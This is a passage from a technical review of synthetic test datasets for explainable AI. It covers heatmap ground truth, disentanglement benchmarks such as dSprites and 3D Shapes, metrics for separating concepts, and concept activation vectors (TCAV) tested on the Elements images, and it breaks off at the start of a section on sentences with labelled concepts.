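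$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Each $I$ is a small group of units that outputs 1 if its value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. If all three values match, the sum is 3 and $C$ is 1, but if only two match, $C$ is 0. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally for or against a given answer, and the background does not matter.

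The researchers scored each heatmap by combining the share of its importance that lay on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant area it covered. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5. Several results depended on settings that users often leave at their defaults. Integrated Gradients failed with its usual black starting image but passed when it started from the true background, a very dark grey (20 in each colour channel). Whether LIME passed depended on the program used to divide the image into segments. A version of SHAP for neural networks found the relevant pixels but often failed to show whether they counted for or against the answer.

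Zhang and colleagues also used the network to test the usual heatmap checks that don't need a known answer. One check inserts pixels into an image in order of importance and records how the output changes. They ranked the heatmap methods by this check and by the known correct answer, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The agreement was 0.42, but it fell to 0.02 when they made the network respond unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed to handle, as a trained network may do with unfamiliar images.

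Failure on a hand-built network can show that a method is unreliable in general, because these methods are supposed to work on any network of the relevant type, but it cannot show that the method fails on the networks people actually use. The colour detector switches from 0 to 1 and back within a single step of brightness, and trained networks may rarely behave so abruptly. Passing the test does not prove that a method is reliable on other networks either. *XAI-Units* (2025) nevertheless also uses handmade models, pairing them with synthetic data because a trained model may be imperfect.

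### Newer tests, and measuring importance directly

Other recent tests still train the network and take the correct region from the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Training and testing use different pages, so the network is unlikely to rely on the background, but it may still use only part of a shape. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) proposes pairs of medical scans, one healthy and one with a generated abnormality, that are identical outside a known area, though the network may not use all of that area.

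Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead measure importance on the trained network itself. They extend an earlier test with computer-drawn birds, in which the importance of a part, such as the beak or the wings, is the change in the network's output when the part disappears:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

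Here $f(x)$ is the output for the whole bird and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same image without part *j*. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are familiar to the network. The network does not have to be accurate, because the measurement describes whatever the network has learned.

They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and then into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point of the outline. A third test used tables of three numbers. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the six methods tested on silhouettes scored 0.29 to 0.38. The best score on time series was 0.52. On the tables, Gradient scored 0.98 and the next best method scored 0.78.

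For the tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a number's importance as the change in output when the number falls by one step, a hundredth of its range. Gradient scored high because it measures the effect of a tiny change, which is almost the same quantity. Methods that compare the input with zero measure something different, and their lower scores do not show that they measure it badly.

Judging importance by removing one object at a time can also give a different correct heatmap from the one a rule suggests. Under the conditional rule in the table above, a picture with the large box and an A has the label 0, and either object alone also gives 0. If the network follows the rule exactly, neither removal changes its answer, so both objects seem unimportant. Kim and colleagues, however, require the heatmap to mark the large box. They also require it to mark both boxes when both appear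 with a B, although only removing the small one changes the answer. The two definitions agree on the large box with a B, where removing the box changes the answer from 0 to 1 and removing the letter changes nothing. Thirteen of the 15 methods had their worst score on this combination, so that failure does not depend on which definition is right.

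## Images that cover every combination of factors

The letters and boxes came in 12 combinations, few enough to check one at a time. Two larger datasets, dSprites and 3D Shapes, cover hundreds of thousands of combinations. Researchers mostly use them to study disentanglement, which means that each part of a representation encodes only one concept. They train a network on the images, usually without labels, and then compare its representation of each image with the factors that produced it. Networks have separated the factors unreliably, and have done worse when two factors are correlated in the training images.

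### Two complete datasets

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made *dSprites* to test methods that learn without labels. Each image shows one white shape on a black background. The colour images in *3D Shapes Dataset*, by Burgess and Kim (2018), each show one object on a floor in front of a wall.

| dSprites | Values | 3D Shapes | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (square, ellipse, heart) | 3 | Object shape | 4 |
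| Size | 6 | Object size | 8 |
| Orientation | 40 | Orientation | 15 |
| Horizontal position | 32 | Floor colour | 10 |
| Vertical position | 32 | Wall colour | 10 |
| | | Object colour | 10 |
| All combinations | 737,280 | All combinations | 480,000 |

Each total is the product of the numbers above it, because every combination appears exactly once. This makes the factors independent, so knowing an image's shape gives no information about its size or any other factor. In dSprites, a third of the images at each of the six sizes show a heart, a third show a square and a third show an ellipse.

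When a dataset covers every combination of factors, a probe for size can't succeed by detecting shape instead. For any image, researchers can find another that differs in only one factor. They can also create a correlation of any strength by sampling some combinations more often than others, and still test on the full set. However, each added factor multiplies the number of images. A seventh factor with ten values would increase 3D Shapes from 480,000 images to 4.8 million.

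### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Most of this research uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, while training pushes the numbers towards independent normal distributions. Researchers call these numbers latents, a term they also use for the units of a sparse autoencoder. Ideally, each factor has one latent to itself and any spare latents stay unused.

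Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, measure how close a network comes to this ideal. For each factor, they train a predictor that takes the latents as input, and record how important each latent is to the prediction. If $R_{ij}$ is the importance of latent *i* for factor *j*, and there are *K* factors, the disentanglement of latent *i* is

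$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}$$

The score is 1 if the latent matters for one factor only, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that weights each latent by its total importance, so unused latents have no effect. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor instead of each latent, with the number of latents as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 if a single latent carries all the information about the factor. Informativeness is the prediction error, so lower is better.

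Here are four possible importance tables for two latents, A and B, and two factors, size and colour.

| | A for size | A for colour | B for size | B for colour | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanly separated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly mixed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Evenly mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both factors in A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

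In the partly mixed case, $D_A = 1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.28$. A latent can therefore have four fifths of its importance in one factor and still score below 0.3, so these scores can't be read as percentages. The last row shows why there are two scores. Completeness is perfect because each factor is in a single latent, but disentanglement is not, because both factors are in the same one.

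The score also depends on the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams tested several networks on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle. The latents of an ordinary VAE scored 0.67 on disentanglement with a linear predictor and 0.86 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Part of the difference may come from the angle around the teapot, which runs in a full circle. A single number can't represent a full circle without a jump, and several latents behaved like the sine or cosine of the angle. A network that uses several latents for one factor can keep that factor separate from the others and still score poorly on completeness.

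### Why independent factors can still be mixed

Complete coverage makes the factors independent, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that looking for independent factors is not enough to find the true ones. For example, rotating two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent, even though each is a mixture of the original two.

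Suppose a program draws a shape whose size depends on $z_1$ and whose brightness depends on $z_2$, and that these are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables (one with its sign reversed, which makes no difference):

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. A scatter plot of $u_1$ against $u_2$ would therefore look like one of $z_1$ against $z_2$, a round cloud. But raising $u_1$ by 1 while $u_2$ stays fixed raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by 0.71, so the shape becomes both larger and brighter.

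Rewriting the program to take $u_1$ and $u_2$ as its inputs would not change which images it produces or how often it produces each one. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot distinguish the two programs. If its latents match $u_1$ and $u_2$, they perfectly disentangle the inputs of the rewritten program, but each one is an even mix of the original program's inputs.

The theorem covers all independent continuous variables, not only Gaussian ones. Two uniform variables fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees would produce a diamond, which is easy to detect. The proof therefore uses a more complicated transformation that mixes the variables but leaves their distribution unchanged.

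Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make disentanglement impossible in practice. A network's design and training make some solutions more likely than others, and these biases might happen to suit the way real images arise, though this has to be tested empirically.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 VAEs, covering every combination of six methods for encouraging independent latents, six strengths of that encouragement, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The datasets included dSprites, 3D Shapes, and versions of dSprites with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* in the background. All the models had the same architecture and ten latents.

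No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a bad setting to score higher than a good one.

This matters more because lucky runs are hard to recognise. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between the disentanglement scores and quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error. They also took the setting that had scored best with one seed, used it to train a model with another seed, and compared that model with one chosen at random. The table shows how often the model with the chosen setting did at least as well.

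| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A setting that works on one dataset is therefore little better than a random choice on another. Even the 80.7% figure depends on having labels for the dataset in question, and anyone who has those labels could train on them. Researchers who chose models for Colored MNIST faced a similar problem.

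Locatello and colleagues also tested whether a classifier needs fewer examples to learn to predict the factors from disentangled latents. They divided the classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. This ratio was not reliably higher for models with higher disentanglement scores. They advise caution about this result, because few of their models were well disentangled, and they did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

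### When two factors go together

In these experiments the factors were independent, which is the easiest case. In photographs of people, by contrast, foot length and height go together, and a network might store both as a single factor of size. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to find out what happens. They sampled the images so that two factors stayed close to a straight line. If *a* and *b* are the values of the two factors, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chance of drawing that combination is proportional to

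$$e^{-(a-b)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

A smaller $\sigma$ makes the correlation stronger. In 3D Shapes, for example, $\sigma$ = 0.2 means small objects mostly face one way and large objects the other. The other factors still vary freely.

Träuble and colleagues then measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the latents, using the same six kinds of VAE.

| Correlation of size and orientation in 3D Shapes | Entanglement of that pair | Median of the other pairs |
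|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Moderate (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |

When two factors were strongly correlated, two latents typically each encoded a mix of both. One followed the correlation, from small objects facing one way to large objects facing the other, and the second captured departures from it. This entanglement stayed within the correlated pair, so a disentanglement score averaged over all factors could obscure it. The effect was much smaller in dSprites, where the entanglement of orientation and horizontal position rose only from 0.11 to 0.17.

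The training objective encourages this mixing. A VAE's latents are independent under its prior. If one latent controlled size and another controlled orientation, the VAE would generate small and large objects with the same distribution of orientations, but in the training images size and orientation are correlated. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model of this kind can match the distribution of the images perfectly only if its latents mix the factors. If the factors were independent, both mixed and separate latents could match it.

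One model with mixed latents still handled new combinations of factors. Träuble and colleagues tested this model, which was trained with the strong correlation, on large objects at orientations that never occurred with that size in training. It reconstructed the objects correctly, and their latents extended the regular grid formed by those of the training images.

Sauer and Geiger got a worse result with the ten-colour version of the coloured digits. When they trained a VAE with two latents, each latent changed both colour and shape. Adding latents did not help. The latents formed separate clusters, and the model could not produce a green zero if all the zeros in training were red. This evidence comes from visual inspection rather than a score. The difference from 3D Shapes is still plausible, because size and orientation change in small steps and departed slightly from the line relating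 them, while the coloured digits included almost no digits in another digit's colour.

A small number of labels can considerably reduce the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues labelled size and orientation in 100 images, about 0.02% of 3D Shapes, and used the labels to identify the two mixed latents and fit a linear formula that recovers the factors from them. Under the strong correlation, the pair's entanglement fell from 0.38 to 0.17, still about twice the level of the other pairs, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Under the moderate correlation, 100 labels lowered it to 0.10, close to normal. The linear formula can fail for factors with no natural order, such as object colour, and a small neural network sometimes worked better for these.

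Träuble and colleagues' other remedy uses pairs of images instead of labels. The two images in a pair differ in exactly one factor, which is not labelled. Models trained this way often reached a perfect disentanglement score, however strong the correlation, even though the pairs themselves preserved it. For example, when size was the factor that differed, it changed only as much as the orientation allowed. Such pairs are easy to make from a complete dataset. They suggest that neighbouring video frames could also serve as pairs, for instance when a robot arm moves and the rest of the scene stays still.

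### Finding concepts in a trained network

The same problem arises when researchers search a trained network for concepts without using concept labels. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The network had learned that most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background. An explanation can reveal this mistake only if it has separate concept vectors for darkness and pumpkins, but the two are correlated in the training data.

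Leemann and colleagues ask when a method is guaranteed to recover the true factors. They assume that the network's activations are a linear mixture of the factors, which rules out the complicated transformations in Locatello and colleagues' proof. Two classical methods then have guarantees:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for uncorrelated directions at right angles to one another. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and lie at right angles in the activations.
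- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent directions at any angle. It recovers the factors if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. It would detect the diamond made by two uniform variables, but not the rotation of two Gaussian ones.

Neither guarantee covers correlated factors. Leemann and colleagues propose disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), which uses where factors appear in the image rather than how often they occur together. If each factor affects different pixels, the right concept vectors are those whose gradients highlight separate regions. They prove that this works however the factors are correlated, provided the network responds only to changes the factors can cause. A related method has the weaker requirement that the factors' effects on the pixels be orthogonal, but adds a condition on how the sizes of those effects vary.

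One study trained a classifier on 3D Shapes, with labels that depended on object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. It then correlated the floor and wall colours and used the scores from Eastwood and Williams' framework to measure how well the discovered directions matched the factors.

| Correlation of floor and wall colour | Original activations | ICA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.652 | 0.369 |
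| s = 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.311 | 0.392 |
| s = 0.15 | 0.244 | 0.309 | 0.411 |
| s = 0.1 (strongest) | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.435 |

ICA was clearly best when the colours were independent, but a correlation between just two of the six factors halved its score. DMA's score did not fall, so the correlation probably did not lower scores in general. Leemann and colleagues think ICA partly recovers at the strongest correlation because the two colours then behave almost like one factor.

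DMA was the best method under correlation, but its score of about 0.4 shows that it separated the concepts poorly. This is probably partly because its main assumption fails for some factors. An object's colour and shape affect the same pixels, as they do in the coloured digits, so DMA has the least information for separating the two concepts that many of these tests try to separate. The network may also have discarded floor colour and object size, which were not used to define the labels, and no method could then have recovered them. DMA did better on four kinds of VAE trained with correlated factors, where it had the highest score in 11 of 12 cases, but the best of those scores was only 0.748.

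Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to a network trained on photographs of birds. One direction it found ran from black birds to white ones, which looks like a sensible concept. But nobody knows the true factors behind the photographs, so they could compare the directions only with human annotations.

### Testing the scores themselves

All these results rely on the scores being right. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on cases with a known answer, as other researchers do with heatmaps. They computed the latents from the factors by formula instead of training networks, so they knew whether the latents were separate, mixed or pure noise.

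Besides disentanglement, they examined two other common scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different latent and averages the correlations within the pairs. R² is the share of the factors' variation that a linear model can predict from all the latents together. Of 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues found on related topics, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used Eastwood and Williams' scores.

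MCC can be high when factors are correlated, even if the latents don't separate them. Suppose one latent is twice the size plus the colour, and another is the size plus twice the colour, with both factors scaled to variance 1. If the factors are independent, each latent has a correlation of 0.89 with its matching factor. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, each latent's correlation with its matching factor rises to 0.99, although the latents are mixed exactly as before. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, mixed latents had MCCs as high as 0.97.

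R² did not have this problem, but it measures how well a linear formula can recover the factors from the latents. The evenly mixed variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ would get a perfect R² because such a formula recovers both factors from them. The disentanglement score fell to nearly zero for mixed latents. Joshi and colleagues count this as an error, since the latents had lost no information, but a low score is correct if the goal is to test whether each latent carries one concept.

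The number of latents also affects the scores. When Joshi and colleagues spread five factors over more and more mixed latents, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though every latent still mixed the factors. When they instead gave each factor its own group of latents, such as a sine and a cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the groups grew, even though the factors stayed separate.

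With few samples, even noise can score well, because some latent will match a factor by chance, and the best match improves as the number of latents grows. In one setting with half as many latents as samples, random numbers had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, a limit that studies of language models, with thousands of activations per layer, easily exceed. They recommend always reporting a random representation's score for comparison.

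These findings do not overturn the results from the complete datasets. Locatello and colleagues used independent factors, with ten latents for the five or six factors in dSprites and 3D Shapes. That is about two latents per factor, and at two per factor all the scores that Joshi and colleagues compared still distinguished mixed latents from separate ones. Results for correlated factors or very large sets of latents need more careful interpretation. Joshi and colleagues also left out categorical factors, such as shape in dSprites (square, ellipse or heart), so it is less certain how the scores behave for those.

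## The Elements images: does a concept vector mean one concept?

Researchers find a concept vector from examples they choose, such as images with and without stripes, whereas the methods in the previous section search for concepts without labels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced these vectors along with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which scores how a class depends on a concept. The scores are easy to misread if the vector also represents something else the striped images share. Nicolson and colleagues made a set of synthetic images, Elements, to find out when this happens.

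### A test with captions

Kim and colleagues first tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom. They trained four networks, each on a different training set. In one set, the caption always named the class. In the other three, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the class name with a probability that differed between sets. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both, so they tested all four on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it used the picture.

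To find a concept vector in layer *l*, they record the layer's activations for the concept images and for random images, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector $v$ has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images. For the caption concept, the images showed the caption with all other pixels shuffled. The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept in image *x* is

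$$S(x) = \nabla h_{k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations and $h_k$ computes the class's output from them. $S$ is positive if a small step towards the concept would raise that output. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is so:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has two units, the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for four zebra images are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0.5). The sensitivities are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs, so if the last gradient were (−5, 0), the score would still be 0.75, although the average sensitivity would drop to −0.3. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the sensitivities instead.

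Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

In the caption experiment, the scores agreed with the accuracy test. For cabs, the networks used the picture more than the caption regardless of how reliable the training captions were, and the picture concept had a high score. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score rose as the training captions became less reliable. Heatmaps were much less informative. When 50 people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

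Accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth because, as with shape and texture, removing a cue does not show whether a misleading one would change the answer. The experiment was also easy for concept vectors, because the caption and the object were in different parts of the image and the researchers could show each alone. Colour and shape are harder to separate because they belong to the same object.

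### What Elements controls

An Elements image contains several objects, each with seven properties: colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, position, and a small shift in how the texture lies on the object. The standard version has four objects per image, six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spots and diagonal stripes). A simple version has three colours and four shapes. Each class is a combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted green squares", and an image can belong to several classes. The simple version has 69 classes, of which 33 are pairs and 36 are triples.

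Stripes and triangles can occur on different objects in the same image, so a network must find both in one object to recognise a striped triangle. This isn't necessary in dSprites and 3D Shapes, which have one object per image. Nicolson and colleagues argue that a network can be accurate on all the classes only if it represents every concept and uses it correctly. Their network for the standard version was 99.98% accurate on new images.

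Researchers can choose which concepts occur together in the training images and, separately, choose concept images to define what the vector should represent. The positive images for "red" contain only red objects, whose other properties vary within the limits of the dataset, and the negative images are a random selection.

### When red objects are always triangles

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector for concept $c_1$ entangled with a second concept $c_2$ if

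$$a^{+}_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1} > a^{-}_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1}$$

for all activations $a^{+}_{c_2}$ from the positive images for $c_2$ and all activations $a^{-}_{c_2}$ from the negative ones. The red vector is entangled with "triangle", for example, if every triangle image lies further along it than every negative image. This is a strict condition. The classifiers behind the vectors are typically only 80 to 95% accurate, so few vectors would meet it exactly even for their own concept. In practice the researchers mostly compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

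They trained one network on each of three versions of the simple dataset, and computed TCAV scores for "striped triangles" in the first two.

| Rule for the training images | Similarity of the red and triangle vectors | Concepts with high TCAV scores |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination equally likely | No positive similarity | Stripes, triangle |
| Red objects are always triangles | Slightly positive | Stripes, triangle, red |
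| Red objects are always triangles, and triangles are always red | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept | – |

Whether an image contains a striped triangle doesn't depend on colour, so a correct explanation should not give red a high score. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score in the second version is misleading. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles and the network classified all of them correctly, so the researchers infer that it probably does not use red.

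That inference is weak. Under the second rule, any striped red object is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making mistakes on images that follow the rule. The test images probably followed it. If all combinations were equally likely, about 29% of images with four objects would contain a striped triangle, but 47% of the test images did. A more direct test would be to show the network red striped squares, which it never saw in training, and count how often it reports a striped triangle.

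Still, a high score for red is possible even if red has no effect on the network's answer. Suppose each image contains one object, and a layer has two units. The first is 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and the second is 1 for triangles and 0 for other shapes, so the layer separates the two concepts perfectly. Suppose also that the three colours are equally common, red objects are always triangles, and objects of other colours are equally likely to be any of the four shapes. The positive images for red then have average activations of (1, 1). Of the random images, a third are red and half are triangles, so their average is (1/3, 1/2). The difference between the two averages is (2/3, 1/2), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1.

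If the output for "striped triangles" rises with the triangle unit and does not depend on the red unit, every image has a positive sensitivity to this vector. The TCAV score for red is therefore 1, even though the network does not use red for this class. The example uses the difference between two averages as the concept vector, a common alternative to training a classifier. A classifier could give the triangle unit less weight, because colour separates the two sets just as well without shape.

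The entanglement in this example comes from the concept images. The third version of Elements is an extreme case. If the concept images follow the dataset's rule, the positive images for red and for triangle should all be red triangles, so the two concept vectors would be nearly the same whatever the network had learned. To find out how much the network contributes, researchers could keep the second training set and define "red" with red squares and circles, although those images would be unlike the ones the network was trained on.

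Rane and colleagues found high concept scores for a microscope mark that a skin-cancer network never saw in training. They also tested a network that had learned to rely on the mark, using images with a timestamp, which no training image had contained. The timestamp's ordinary concept score ranged from 0.5% to 11% of the total importance across sets of images, while its score based on differences between averages stayed near 9%. Neither score rose steadily as the timestamp and the mark became more correlated, so correlation cannot fully explain the scores.

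Mutually exclusive concepts also affect one another's vectors. In Elements, the vectors for red, blue and green often had negative similarities, so the red vector also represented "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to how the network encodes colours. The concept images could contribute too, since the positive images for red contain no blue or green objects. The effect was weaker with six colours, as geometry would suggest, because three directions spaced as far apart as possible have a similarity of −0.5 with each other, while six have −0.2.

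### Location and layer

A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears. When Nicolson and colleagues used positive images with stripes only on the left, the vector had its largest values at the left of the activation map. Such vectors can be useful for showing that a class depends on location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the scores for stripes and triangles on the left were high, while those for the right often did not differ significantly from the scores of random vectors.

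A concept vector from one layer generally has no exact equivalent in another. Many networks apply ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 2 to an activation of 3 raises the ReLU output by 2, but adding 2 to an activation of −1 raises it by only 1, so no fixed change in the later layer matches the earlier change for every image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match requires the function between the two layers to be linear, apart from a component whose value repeats each time the concept vector is added to its input.

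TCAV scores can therefore contradict each other across layers. For "solid red squares", one layer's score implied that crosses made the class more likely and the next layer's score implied the opposite, although classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. To measure how often this happens, the researchers computed

$$\text{consistency} = |2q - 1|$$

where $q$ is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0.5 if three out of four do. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on a sample of ImageNet classes, but 23% and 14% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less.

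### Skin lesions and the choice of negative examples

To see whether these problems matter outside synthetic images, Nicolson and colleagues set up an experiment similar to an earlier study of skin-cancer diagnosis. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and took concept images from a second collection, in which experts had labelled features such as regular and irregular blood vessels. Nicolson and colleagues added their own labels for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are possible spurious cues.

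With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where 50% is chance. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, but the vectors for opposite concepts were now often the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others.

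The researchers suggest that this is because the two concepts shared the same negative images. Comparing either regular or irregular vessels with no vessels produces a direction that partly represents "vessels". Isolating regularity would require comparing regular vessels with irregular ones. Kim and colleagues had proposed this kind of vector, which they call relative, for related concepts such as striped and dotted textures.

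Little in the TCAV scores suggested a problem. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores were also similar with either set of negatives. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless rejected both sets of medical vectors, one because the classifiers were poor and the other because the vectors did not seem to represent their labels. People tend to trust an explanation that agrees with what they know, so checking only the final scores would be risky here.

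The vectors for the spurious cues were better, and their classifiers were 80 to 90% accurate. The dark-border vector mostly represented borders at the top of the image, and randomly flipping the concept images improved its classifier's accuracy but barely changed this pattern. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. For rulers, two layers gave opposite results, and their classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either layer.

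Nicolson and colleagues recommend that researchers who use concept vectors compute them in several layers, check that related concepts have the expected similarities, and plot which parts of the image a vector depends on. Almost none of the medical imaging and computer vision studies they reviewed had made these checks. They also warn that a high TCAV score may be due to an entangled concept.

### Forcing vectors apart

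Concept vectors can also be used to change a network, which causes damage if the vectors are entangled. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) train all the vectors together and penalise any pair that is not at right angles. They tested this on photographs of celebrities and on computer-drawn birds, where 70% of the birds with a given beak had a particular tail. In both datasets, the vectors ended up at or near right angles and, on average, separated images with and without each concept almost as well as before. But some concepts lost accuracy, and "young" lost the most in one network. When the penalty was too large, overall accuracy fell sharply.

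For a controlled test, they trained a network to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. They then tried to stop the network from using the timestamp by removing activations along the timestamp's vector. With the ordinary vector, accuracy improved slightly on images with timestamps but dropped significantly on clean images. With the vector from the joint training, the network did well on both.

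The box and the timestamp appeared separately in many of these images, so it was possible to tell them apart from the data. If two concepts always occur together, as in the third version of Elements, many pairs of directions are at right angles, and it is impossible to tell from the images which direction in a pair is "red". A similarity of zero would then show only that the penalty had made the two directions perpendicular.

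### A distracting shape in time series

Some methods group a network's activations into concepts automatically, so nobody has to choose examples. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) do this for networks that classify time series, such as machine vibrations. Their method marks where each concept occurs in a series and scores that concept's importance to each class. They tested it on noisy waves of 400 time steps, each with a shape added at a random position. In one task, the shape was a square bump in the first class and a round bump in the second.

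In another test, they added a third shape to some series in both classes. It appeared in 40% of the first class and 60% of the second, in 50% of each, or in 60% of the first and 40% of the second. In the 50% case, the third shape doesn't help predict the class. In the other two cases, it alone predicts the class correctly 60% of the time, while the intended shapes predict it perfectly. The network therefore had little to gain from using the third shape, unlike in Colored MNIST, where the spurious cue is the better predictor in training.

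Holzapfel and colleagues compared *CENDRe* with ECLAD-ts, an earlier method, on two scores. The location score measures how well the concepts match the location of the known shapes, and the importance score measures how much of the importance goes to concepts that match them. Without a distracting shape, *CENDRe* averaged 0.65 on location, against 0.74 for ECLAD-ts, and 0.79 on importance, against 0.56. With the distracting shape, *CENDRe* was again slightly worse on location and noticeably better on importance. One variant of *CENDRe* found no concepts in 5 of 54 runs with the distracting shape.

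The results with the distracting shape combine all three percentages, so they don't show whether performance fell when the shape became informative. A similar test used frequency bands instead of shapes, with a distracting band in half of each class's series. For the three pairs of bands, the distracting band lowered *CENDRe*'s importance score by only 0.02 to 0.03, for instance from 0.82 to 0.79.

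These scores may be too lenient to detect a mistake. Holzapfel and colleagues also count the absence of a shape as a correct concept, located wherever the shape is not. A concept that marked only the distracting triangle would therefore match "no square here" and could count as correct. They acknowledge that they have no direct ground truth for what the networks rely on, and assume it is the shapes they added. Removing the third shape from a series and recording the change in the network's output would test that assumption.

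## Sentences with four labelled concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether concepts that a network represents separately can also be changed separately. It uses sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and domain can be set independently. Judging by the scores used for the image datasets, most latents in the paper's sparse autoencoders tracked only one concept, but steering those latents changed several concepts at once.

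### The sentences and the models

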